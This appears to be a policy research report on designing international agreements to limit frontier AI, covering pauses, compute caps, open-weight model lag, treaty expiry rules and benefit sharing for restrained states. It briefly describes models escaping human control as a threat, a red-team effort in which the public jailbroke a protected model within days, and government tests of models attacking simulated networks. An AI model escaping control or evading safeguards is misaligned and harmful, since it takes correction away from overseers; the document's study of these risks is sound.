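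Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubted that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume development after a pause. Developers would also keep discovering better training methods during the pause, so capabilities could jump as soon as the limit rose. If China stole those methods, it might end the pause by using them. Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute or delay deployment. A cap on each training run would do little to limit a company like Anthropic, which used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of its 2026 models. A cap on all research computing would also slow the search for better methods.

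In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected in September that leading companies should not design their own limits. Karpf argued that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf also expected evaluators inside a company to depend on it for pay or future jobs, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had depended on Enron. Bank supervisors are effective because governments require banks to admit them and can impose large fines.

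Amodei partly answers this in his November essay by calling for legislation, and OpenAI gave its competitors useful information when it published its loss record. But Karpf's concern about self-interest remains, because a limit on every developer's speed would preserve the leaders' advantage. Governments could set the limits themselves, perhaps through an agreement such as Britain's proposed Manchester Compact. They would then need to employ their own evaluators and have access to companies' unreleased models.

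## Should obligations expire as capabilities spread?

A state that has promised to forgo a capability may later find it in a model that anyone can download. The agreement can then either release the state from its promise or hold the state to it, and both choices have drawbacks. The faster capabilities spread, the sooner states face this choice.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the spread of capabilities as a time lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a released closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Epoch AI compares models on its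 own capability index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, does the same for hacking alone. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, uses several benchmarks, some of them unpublished.

| Follower | Lag behind the leading released model | Date of the evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
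| Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo | 177 days | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, average | 4 months | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, hacking only | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Barry |
| Chinese models, average | 7 months (range 4–14) | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, from China | 8 months | April 2026 | CAISI |
| Models that fit on one gaming chip | 6–12 months | August 2025 | Epoch AI |

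The gaming chip in the last row costs less than $2,500. Epoch AI cautions that developers tune small models for particular benchmarks more often than large ones, so the real lag may be longer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of a given level of benchmark performance drops five- to tenfold a year.

The measured gap between open models and the leaders depends heavily on the test. V4 Pro was about two months behind the American leaders on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the open-weight lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. A clause that released states from their obligations once an open model "matched" a forbidden one could therefore take effect several months too early if the parties relied on public scores. All these figures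 are measured from release dates, so they leave out any time the leader spent using the model privately.

"Matched" is hard to define even on a single test. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave an earlier model, Kimi K3, a simulated corporate network to attack. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best released closed models completed it in six or seven. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders. Judged by average score, the capability had not spread, but an attacker needs only one success, and ten attempts may be affordable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long run on such a network cost about $46 with another open model, GLM-5.2. The network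 had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

### The case for letting a ban lapse

Suppose ten states have promised not to build or use models that can find and exploit software flaws, and a company outside the agreement publishes one. Criminals in the ten states can download it, while hospitals and banks that obey the law cannot use it to check their own systems. The ban no longer keeps the capability from anyone who would misuse it, and officials who keep enforcing it lose credibility when they defend the parts of the agreement that still work. American export law addresses this problem through its foreign availability test.

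Enforcement also becomes more intrusive. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner draws a comparison with uranium. If better technology kept reducing the amount needed for a bomb, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because weapons depend on a scarce material. Models that run on local hardware have no such bottleneck after release. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that such models have already ended any prospect of detecting misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

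### The case for keeping it

A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is just as dangerous when many people have it, and the total risk is higher. Suppose each holder has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using the model to start an epidemic. With ten holders the yearly risk is about 0.001%, and with a million holders it is about 63%.

This is a strong argument against letting the model spread, but a weaker one for keeping a ban on building it once it has spread. When a million people already have the model, one more government with a copy adds almost nothing to the 63%. Better screening of DNA orders or faster vaccine production would reduce the risk, and an agreement can require those measures however many people have the model.

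The ban is still useful while the capability has spread only to rival governments. Even if six states have a closed model that could help make a pathogen, the public does not have it, and every additional holder creates another chance of theft or careless release. The decision to end such a ban should therefore depend on when the weights become public rather than on China's seven-month lag.

Closed models also keep some protection that open ones lose. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. Anyone running the model on their own computers can strip out its safeguards. AISI points out that a developer cannot withdraw weights after publishing them. So if an agreement lifts a ban on a capability too early, and a member then publishes the weights, reinstating the ban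 cannot restore the old position.

### Old capabilities for followers, new ones for leaders

Better training methods help poor and rich developers in different ways. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, where an existing capability becomes cheaper, from a performance effect, where a developer can train a stronger model for the same money. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) drew the same distinction earlier for training data.

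In their example, a large developer is the first to reach "Capability X", and by the time a developer with a moderate budget reaches it, the large developer has something substantially better. Suppose that X takes 10^26 FLOP, which the leader can afford, and that the follower can afford a tenth as much. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year, the follower reaches X after about 15 months. If both compute budgets also grow fourfold a year, it takes less than nine months. In either case, the leader can still afford ten times as much compute as the follower at that point.

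The result is fairly close to the seven months that Epoch AI measured for China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. The match may be partly coincidental, since this spending covers much more than training and followers can also learn from the leader's outputs.

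New dangers normally appear first in the leading developers' models, so duties to test for them and report them should follow the frontier. These duties can lapse for older models, because another report on a given level of capability adds little once everyone knows what models at that level can do. A ban on models at a given level has to stay at that level, even though the access effect makes it cheaper to reach every year.

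### The time to prepare

Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the period between when people can clearly forecast a dangerous capability and when models with that capability become widely available. If developers see a capability coming three months before the leading model reaches it, and open models follow four months after the leader, the buffer lasts seven months. Earlier forecasts or later releases of open models would lengthen it. Toner supports modestly delaying the release of open models but thinks trying to stop the spread indefinitely is futile.

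The delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses it to prepare. Toner suggests, for instance, helping power and water companies improve their security and stockpiling protective equipment against epidemics. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise urge governments to reduce the harm from a given level of diffusion, because controlling development gets harder as the number of developers grows.

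Hacking is the danger most likely to fade, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But AISI found that open models' lag behind closed ones had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026, and repairs have to reach users within that time. Repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped. An old model's hacking ability becomes less dangerous as organisations install updates faster, but it remains dangerous for equipment that nobody updates.

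Biological defences take longer. People would have to develop vaccines, build factories and persuade DNA suppliers in many countries to screen their orders. A lag of four to eight months is far too short for this, and some pathogens might remain dangerous even with these defences in place.

Toner does not extend the argument to AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. If nobody can control a type of system, it does not become less dangerous when more people have it. Toner also accepts that very fast progress could bring several new threats at once and leave too little time to adapt to any of them.

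A ban whose only purpose was to prevent a military or commercial advantage can lapse once the other side has the same capability. It needs no defensive programme first.

### How treaties end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied how an agreement capping training compute might loosen or end. Finke calls a condition for raising the cap a "relaxation condition" and a condition for permanently ending the agreement a "termination condition". A survey of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The treaties mostly set a duration or rules for withdrawal.

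| Treaty | Duration | Notice needed to leave | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later indefinite | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
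| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | None |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), 1991 | 15 years | 6 months | None; its last successor has expired |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months | None |

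The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and Article X required a conference 25 years later to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The article did not give members the option of simply ending the treaty. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote, along with a package that strengthened the five-yearly reviews and restated the goal of disarmament. The treaty still banned the same weapon, but if an AI agreement used a fixed amount of compute to define what its members gave up, a renewal after 25 years would ban something quite different from what they had first given up.

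Article X also lets a member leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed it before the notice period ended, and withdrew again in 2003. Many members still do not recognise the withdrawal. A clause meant to provide an orderly exit can therefore leave a state's membership in dispute for decades.

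Without an exit clause, a state has few legal grounds for leaving a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets the parties end a treaty at any time if all of them consent. If a treaty is silent on withdrawal, a state generally may not leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 allows exit after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Finke thinks a change might qualify if it gave a state outside the agreement a realistic chance of overtaking its members. The ordinary spread of AI capabilities almost certainly would not, because everyone drafting these agreements expects it. States that want relief from an obsolete ban should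 therefore write the conditions for it into the text.

### Finke's tests and recommendation

Finke judges possible conditions by four tests, listed here from most to least weight. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Preservation of sovereignty is whether members keep a plausible way out. Verifiability is whether every member can tell when the condition holds, and precedent is whether something similar has worked before.

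| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Expiry on a fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Members may leave after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| A period without harmful AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| One worldwide AI project replaces rival ones | Medium | Low | High | Low |
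| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Some of these ratings look generous. An incident-free period under strict limits is weak evidence that AI would be safe without them, as Finke acknowledges. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also stage an incident. If the limits expire on a fixed date, developers can spend the last months preparing to start large training runs the day after.

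Progress in preparedness, including both safety research and society's defences, is the most accurate criterion but is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. An agreement that took the first result as proof of safety would have loosened its limits too soon.

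Finke therefore recommends leaving the conditions for relaxation until later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build.

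The plan gives experts time to work out what safety would require, but an extension needs agreement, so a member that wanted the limits gone could apparently just wait for them to expire. Finke suggests that if unanimity looks unlikely, a subset of members could decide. The cap would also weaken in the meantime. After five years at the sixfold rate, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would permit a model that takes nearly 8 × 10^27 FLOP today, perhaps before anyone had agreed on a condition for loosening it.

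Finke adds that a limit on dangerous capabilities themselves might not need a relaxation condition, because it would not rely on a proxy such as compute. That is plausible for an ability such as replicating without human help, but a ban on hacking ability would still need to expire once defences had caught up.

### Expiry without a decision

Under a relative definition, obligations expire automatically as the frontier advances. With a one-year lag test, a model drops out of scope once it is less capable than the best model from a year earlier. This requires neither a vote nor an assessment of whether the model has become safe. Under an absolute definition, the model stays covered until the parties decide otherwise or a condition they set in advance is met.

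At present, automatic expiry would often come after the capability was already public, because open models trail by less than a year. But expiry would not depend on whether the capability was public. If every developer kept its weights private, a one-year test would still release states from their obligations on a model that the public had never had. And if the agreement stopped the frontier from advancing, the leading model would never drop out of scope, even after equally good models were free to download.

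### One model over three years

Suppose an agreement forbids its members to build any model as capable as V, the best closed model on the day the agreement takes effect. V can exploit software flaws and can help a trained biologist make a pathogen. After 5 months, a developer outside the agreement publishes an equally capable open-weight model, and after 12 months an equivalent runs on a gaming chip. By month 20, defenders have repaired most critical software, but after three years the screening of DNA orders still has serious gaps.

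| Rule for ending the ban | When members may build V | Situation at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Relative definition, one-year lag | Just after month 12 | V's capabilities are public; neither danger is contained |
| Fixed term of two years | Month 24 | The hacking danger is mostly contained, the biological danger is not |
| Yearly review, unanimity needed to lift the ban | Not within three years if one member objects | The ban continues whatever has happened |
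| Yearly review, unanimity needed to renew the ban | Month 12 if one member objects | V's capabilities are public; neither danger is contained |
| Availability trigger: an open model matches V | Month 6, after a month of testing | V's capabilities are public; neither danger is contained |
| Safety trigger: both dangers contained | Not within three years | The biological danger remains |

The two kinds of review differ only in what happens when members disagree, yet one frees V from the ban after a year and the other may never free it. In an agreement between rivals, this default may matter more than how often members meet. A fixed term avoids the dispute, but members have to guess how long it should be. In this case, the ban lasts for 19 months after anyone can download an equivalent model. If nobody had published one, the ban would have ended while V's capabilities were still scarce.

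Under the availability trigger, the length of the ban depends on how quickly the capability spreads. If all the main developers joined and kept their weights secure, an outsider with a hundredth of the compute that V needed would take more than two and a half years to match it at the sixfold rate, and the ban would last that long. It would end early only if it had already failed to stop the capability from spreading. However, as with the open-weight exemption in American export controls, a single publisher can set off the trigger, whether or not the public is ready.

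The safety trigger is the only rule in the table that refers to the reason for the ban. For V it comes too late to help, since by month 36 members have gone 31 months without something everyone else could download. It would be more useful for stronger models that nobody has published. The parties could therefore combine the two triggers, letting members build up to the level of the best open model and keeping anything above it forbidden until it passed the safety tests. Duties such as screening DNA orders would continue in either case.

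Under this combination, the parties would need to compare models separately for each danger. By Epoch AI's measures, open-weight models trail further in hacking than overall, so a limit based on overall capability could let members build a model that is better at hacking than any the public has. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a four-month-old model in hacking but only a six-month-old one overall.

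## What each definition is worth to the states that accept restraint

A state that agrees to forgo frontier AI has to consider what it will still be able to build in several years and how far behind the leader it will be by then. A limit that looks mild at signing can become severe even if its wording stays the same.

### One agreement under seven rules

Suppose the leading state trains its best model with 10^27 FLOP and raises that amount fivefold a year. Every state has the same training methods, which become three times as efficient each year. At these illustrative rates, the leader uses 1.25 × 10^29 FLOP after three years, and each operation achieves 27 times as much as it does today. Another state trains its best model with 10^26 FLOP today. It agrees to a limit and then always trains right up to it.

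If the limit is a fixed 10^26 FLOP, the leader's advantage in compute grows from 10-fold to 1,250-fold. The restrained state still makes progress, because it gets 27 times as much out of the same compute. After about 25 months, it can match today's leading model.

If the limit is a tenth of the leader's compute, the state may use 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP after three years, while the leader uses ten times as much. The state's models improve as fast as the leader's. If the limit is fixed at the capability of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today, the state gains only lower costs. After three years, it can train an equally capable model with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a 27th of the original amount.

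More compute and better methods together improve the leader's models 15-fold a year. A state that is G times behind is therefore ln(G) / ln(15) years behind, and the table uses this formula to express each gap as a lag.

| Limit on the restrained state | Compute it may use after three years | Leader's advantage at signing | Leader's advantage after three years | Lag after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
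| Fixed capability: today's 10^26 FLOP model | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 10-fold | 33,750-fold | 46 months |
| Fixed compute: 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10-fold | 1,250-fold | 32 months |
| Date-anchored: the leader's compute at signing | 10^27 FLOP | None, once the state reaches the limit | 125-fold | 21 months |
| Hybrid: a tenth of the leader's compute at the last two-yearly review | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 10-fold | 50-fold | 17 months |
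| Relative: a tenth of the leader's compute | 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP | 10-fold | 10-fold | 10 months |
| Relative: the leader's compute one year earlier | 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP | 5-fold | 5-fold | 7 months |
| Fixed compute for everyone, including the leader | 10^26 FLOP | 10-fold | None | None |

The one-year rule leaves the state only seven months behind because it combines last year's amount of compute with this year's methods. Under the hybrid rule, the leader's advantage grows from 10-fold just after a review to 250-fold just before the next one. With a review every three months, the advantage would never exceed about 15-fold.

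In the last row, the leader keeps its existing model but may not train another above 10^26 FLOP. New models overtake the old one after about 25 months, and from then on no state has an advantage in training compute. The leader gives up the most. Without the agreement, after three years it would have trained with 1,250 times the ceiling, and the other state, growing at the same rate, with 125 times. The former leader might still have better methods, or more chips to run copies of its models.

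A 1,250-fold gap in compute does not make a model 1,250 times less useful. A government that wants AI mainly for its hospitals and schools may care more about how fast its own models improve, while one that fears domination by the leader will care more about the gap.

### Which promise is easier to keep

A state might secretly break its promise, so it matters how large a training run must be to exceed the limit. The table is based on a hidden cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would need about 12 days to perform 10^24 FLOP.

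| Limit | Smallest forbidden run today | Smallest forbidden run in three years | Time on the hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability | 10^26 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Falls from 3.2 years to 6 weeks |
| Fixed compute | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Stays at 3.2 years |
| A tenth of the leader's compute | 10^26 FLOP | 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP | Rises from 3.2 years to 400 years |

Under a fixed capability limit, building a forbidden model costs less every year, for the state's companies and universities as well as its government. The benefit of cheating depends on the motive. The forbidden model will be nearly four years behind the leading one, so it won't put the violator in the lead, but it can still help someone design a drug or a pathogen.

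Under a relative limit, breaking the promise gets more expensive over time because the limit rises as the leader advances. The state also has less reason to cheat, since it can lawfully build better models every year. However, it may own the enormous clusters needed to train at a tenth of the leader's level. A cluster that completes a legal run in 3 months could match the leader's current run in 30 months, though by then the leader would be using 56 times as much compute. To catch up, the state would have to add many more chips, which inspectors could notice.

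Under a fixed compute limit, the leader's advantage over a state that accepts the limit keeps growing, which gives the state more reason to break the limit or leave the agreement. But the state's threat to leave also weakens. After three years it would need 1,250 times as much compute to catch up, so the leader has less to fear from the state's departure and less reason to deliver what it promised in return. Under the relative limit, the state would need ten times as much, however long the agreement had lasted. A state that accepts a fixed limit should therefore ask for its rewards early.

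If members have no technical means of stopping one another's projects, Finke expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is worth more while states with and without advanced AI still profit from trading with each other, and Finke considers it uncertain whether they will. A limit that makes one side economically unimportant to the other could remove this incentive to comply too.

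A common ceiling treats states most equally, but it also gives them the most to gain from cheating. A state that secretly trains with 10^27 FLOP while everyone else stays at 10^26 takes the lead. If the leader is free to grow, a state that cheats needs 125 times as much compute after three years to catch up. An agreement with a common ceiling would therefore need stricter inspections.

A relative limit is probably the easiest for a follower to comply with, but it keeps the follower permanently behind the leader. If the rule counts only compute, a follower whose methods are ten times more efficient can still match the leader's capability. A lag test based on capability would prevent even that. Drafters could let followers catch up gradually by raising the permitted fraction of the leader's compute. If that fraction started at a tenth and grew by 26% a year, a follower could lawfully match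 the leader's compute after ten years.

### Rewards that keep their value

A reward can also be absolute or relative. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement offers a relative one, access to state-of-the-art AI chips, only to countries that meet safety standards. An International AI Agency would set the standards and check whether countries regulated their frontier developers. A country that lost access could regain it by correcting the problem.

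Belfield would build the scheme in four phases. Each chip would first get a unique identity in a register, which could start with reports from six companies. Suppliers would then document every change of owner, and auditors would make random checks. Later chips would carry security features, such as a way to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answers a coded message. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the scheme only in the last phase. Belfield expected the scheme to affect very little ordinary trade, because the chips it covered made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

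Promising "state-of-the-art" chips keeps the reward valuable as technology improves. If a 2020 treaty had promised members Nvidia's A100, they would now have a right to a chip with about a seventh of the processing performance of the B200. A right to state-of-the-art chips would have included the B200 when it came out. But the treaty would need to specify who decides which chips qualify, or a seller could offer its fourth-best product and call it state-of-the-art. Members could instead have the right to buy any chip that the supplying country's own companies can buy.

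The chips in Belfield's reward can also help a state break its promise. With 100,000 H100s, a state with a limit of 10^26 FLOP could reach the limit in 12 days and train a 10^27 FLOP model in about four months. Access to a model over the internet avoids this risk because the supplier keeps the weights, but it leaves the state dependent on the supplier. The rewards that make a restrained state most independent also make it easiest to defect. Belfield mentions a technical compromise, a chip that slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed certificate. The buyer would own the chip but depend on whoever issues the certificates to keep it working.

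*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things leading states could share to spread the gains from AI: the resources for developing it, access to finished systems, and the money it earns. Each can be fixed or follow the frontier. The table uses the growth rates from the example and assumes a constant price of computing.

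| Reward | Worth after three years | How the supplier could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Today's chips, delivered at signing | They still work but are out of date | Only through controls built into the chips |
| Right to buy the newest chips | Keeps up with the frontier | Refuse further sales |
| Use of today's best model | Free models have probably overtaken it | Cut off access |
| Use of the best released model | Keeps up with released models | Cut off access |
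| Fixed yearly payment | Pays for 27 times as many training runs of a given quality, but for a 125 times smaller share of the leader's run | Stop paying |
| Shares in AI companies | Rise or fall with the industry | Freeze the shares or their dividends |

The last row comes from a proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, in which a public body buys shares in AI companies and their suppliers and distributes the dividends internationally. Recipients would earn more if AI turned out to be more valuable, and perhaps more disruptive, than anyone expected at signing. Under the Windfall Clause, which they also discuss, companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, so recipients would get nothing unless a company became extraordinarily successful.

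The best model is of little use to people who cannot afford it or connect to it. In early 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries, according to Dennis and colleagues, and about a third of the world's population had no reliable internet access. Cash or better networks might help the poorest states more than a guaranteed place near the frontier. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, describes the same inequality in hardware, using the term "Compute South" for countries that have to rent advanced chips from the countries that control them.

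Recipients also have reason to doubt that they would be paid. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues warn that if a leading state suddenly stopped sharing, countries that had planned around its help could be more vulnerable than before.

Some kinds of sharing might even encourage a race. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which a lagging state would otherwise stay out, but receiving AI technology brings it close enough to the leader to start competing. This is most likely if the technology helps the state train new models, and less likely if the state receives money or monitored access instead.

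Agreements can also use penalties. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for an international organisation that would certify whether states met common standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. As AI became a larger part of the economy, the penalty for staying outside would grow without any amendment to the agreement.

### What restrained states might say

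Nobody has yet asked governments to sign such an agreement, so the closest evidence comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. At the treaty's review conference in April 2026, Uganda spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. In its *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026), the group said that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear arsenals indefinitely. It called the duty to disarm "neither optional nor conditional" and described the modernisation of nuclear forces as a new arms race that clearly violated Article VI.

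States that accepted a fixed AI limit would have an even stronger complaint. The nuclear powers have improved their weapons, but a leading AI state could increase its advantage from 10-fold to 1,250-fold in three years without breaking any promise. Article VI has no timetable, and the group also wants a separate convention to eliminate nuclear weapons in phases by specified dates. A permitted fraction that rose every year would give states behind in AI a timetable of this kind.

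A week later Indonesia, speaking for the same group, called peaceful nuclear technology part of the treaty's "grand bargain". According to the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persist. The group also warned against using the arrival of small modular reactors to redefine members' access or create new benchmarks that disadvantage developing countries. An AI agreement that listed permitted chips by name would face the same problem with every new generation of chips.

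The conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure largely to a dispute over Iran, so it is weak evidence that resentment of the treaty's two classes of state is destroying it. But the complaint also comes from outside the Non-Aligned Movement. The news agency IPS quoted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling it "simply wrong" for nuclear-weapon states to expect others to keep their promises while neglecting their own. *A Broken Bargain*, by the think tank BASIC, argues that states increasingly treat the treaty's linked duties as separate.

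The repeated failures also suggest a risk for hybrid definitions. Russia, China and Iran blocked even a decision on strengthening the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). If the hybrid limit in the example could change only by consensus and its first review failed, the limit would stay at 10^26 FLOP, and the leader's advantage would be 6,250-fold by the fourth year. Restrained states would be safer with a formula that applied automatically unless members agreed to change it.

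Developing countries have also begun to say what they want from AI itself. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warned of growing dependence on foreign AI, some of it trained on those countries' own data. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called for benefit-sharing and said that a handful of large economies could not decide the rules alone. In May, the G77 and China (2026), who negotiate together at the UN, had insisted that talks on AI governance keep an explicit focus on development.

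Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In their summary, the co-chairs stressed the need to go beyond access and build countries' capacity to develop, shape and govern AI, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Countries that want this capacity would not accept the use of a foreign model as full compensation for a limit on building their own. The fixed capability line would suit them worst, because they could never develop anything better than they have now.

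Other states care less about building models. Zenobia Chan argued in The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) that which great power has the best model matters less to the region than whether AI is locally relevant, continuously available and politically accessible. A government with these priorities might accept a low limit on training in return for a dependable right to use good models, because continuous availability would matter more to it than a few months' difference in quality.

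For most countries the limit would forbid something they could not do anyway. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but together they could preserve some freedom of choice. Such countries might lose little by signing today, but they would give up the possibility of a joint project later. A fixed compute limit would hold that project back more each year, because the project would have to compete with an ever larger leader.

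### The leading states' case

Leading states can point out that an unequal agreement may still benefit the states it restrains. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never removed the difference between its nuclear and non-nuclear members, but the nuclear security organisation NTI argues that it helped prevent a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. A non-nuclear state is probably safer with five recognised nuclear powers and a few others than if most of its neighbours had nuclear weapons.

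They can also argue that sharing too much would hurt the recipients. Leading developers need scarce chips and skilled people for new research, so diverting these could delay medical or scientific advances that would have spread widely anyway. Having more developers at the frontier could also increase the pressure to skip safety tests. Dennis and colleagues take both concerns seriously but note that a slower pace might be an advantage.

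A common ceiling would also expose the leader to risks that a one-sided limit avoids. Scher and colleagues, who favour restraining everyone, name countries outside the agreement and secret projects inside it as two of the main threats to their plan. A leader that is free of the ceiling can stay ahead of both. Its lead also lets it delay a dangerous model without losing first place, which is part of Anthropic's argument for preserving the American advantage.

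These arguments support keeping the number of frontier developers small, but they give less support to leaving those few developers without any limit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives a national project to secure American dominance a low risk of misuse but a high risk of war and of losing control of AI. It rates all three risks as low under a worldwide halt. The ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt, but they identify a danger that a restrained state would share with everyone else if the leader lost control of its model.

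A leading state might therefore share some benefits out of self-interest. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States could share selected benefits even with competitors, to reassure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. The reassurance would be more convincing if the competitors could keep the benefits after relations deteriorated.

### Threats, suppliers and shared dangers

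The worked example compares amounts of compute, but a restrained state may care most about whether someone can attack it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that advances in AI have made middle powers anxious about their cybersecurity. A ten-month lag that might not harm a school could be disastrous for a bank if the leader's newest model can find flaws that the bank's own tools miss.

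The Non-Aligned Movement wants nuclear-weapon states to make a binding promise never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states without them. As a remedy, an AI agreement could include a similar promise not to use frontier models against states that accept restraint, although it would be hard to prove who was behind a cyberattack. It could also give members early access to defensive models and security fixes. Dennis and colleagues cite a precedent for helping rivals with safety: the United States shares tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions.

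A relative reward can also lose its value if the state receiving it depends on a supplier. American models drew about 93% of visits to the major chatbot websites in August 2025, according to figures from the think tank RAND cited by Third World Network. A state that uses the best American model may be at the frontier and then suddenly lose access. The US government has already changed its position several times on which chips China may buy.

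Some critics think the exchange itself is a bad one. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra attacks proposals for Europe to combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models, and predicts that this would deepen American control over European industry. The risk depends partly on the terms. A contract that requires a country to use one company's cloud, or forbids it to develop competing models, gives the supplier far more power than one that lets the country switch suppliers. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres for developing countries, with help from development banks, and software that users can move between providers.

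Finally, some dangers do not depend on a state's rank. Under the relative limit in the example, the restrained state can match today's leading model after ten months. After three years it can lawfully train a model with about 340 times as much effective compute as that model, counting both the extra operations and the better methods. If ten states have the same limit, ten more governments can build such a model. Each would still be behind the leader, but if the model could escape human control or help start an epidemic, it could do so in ten more places.
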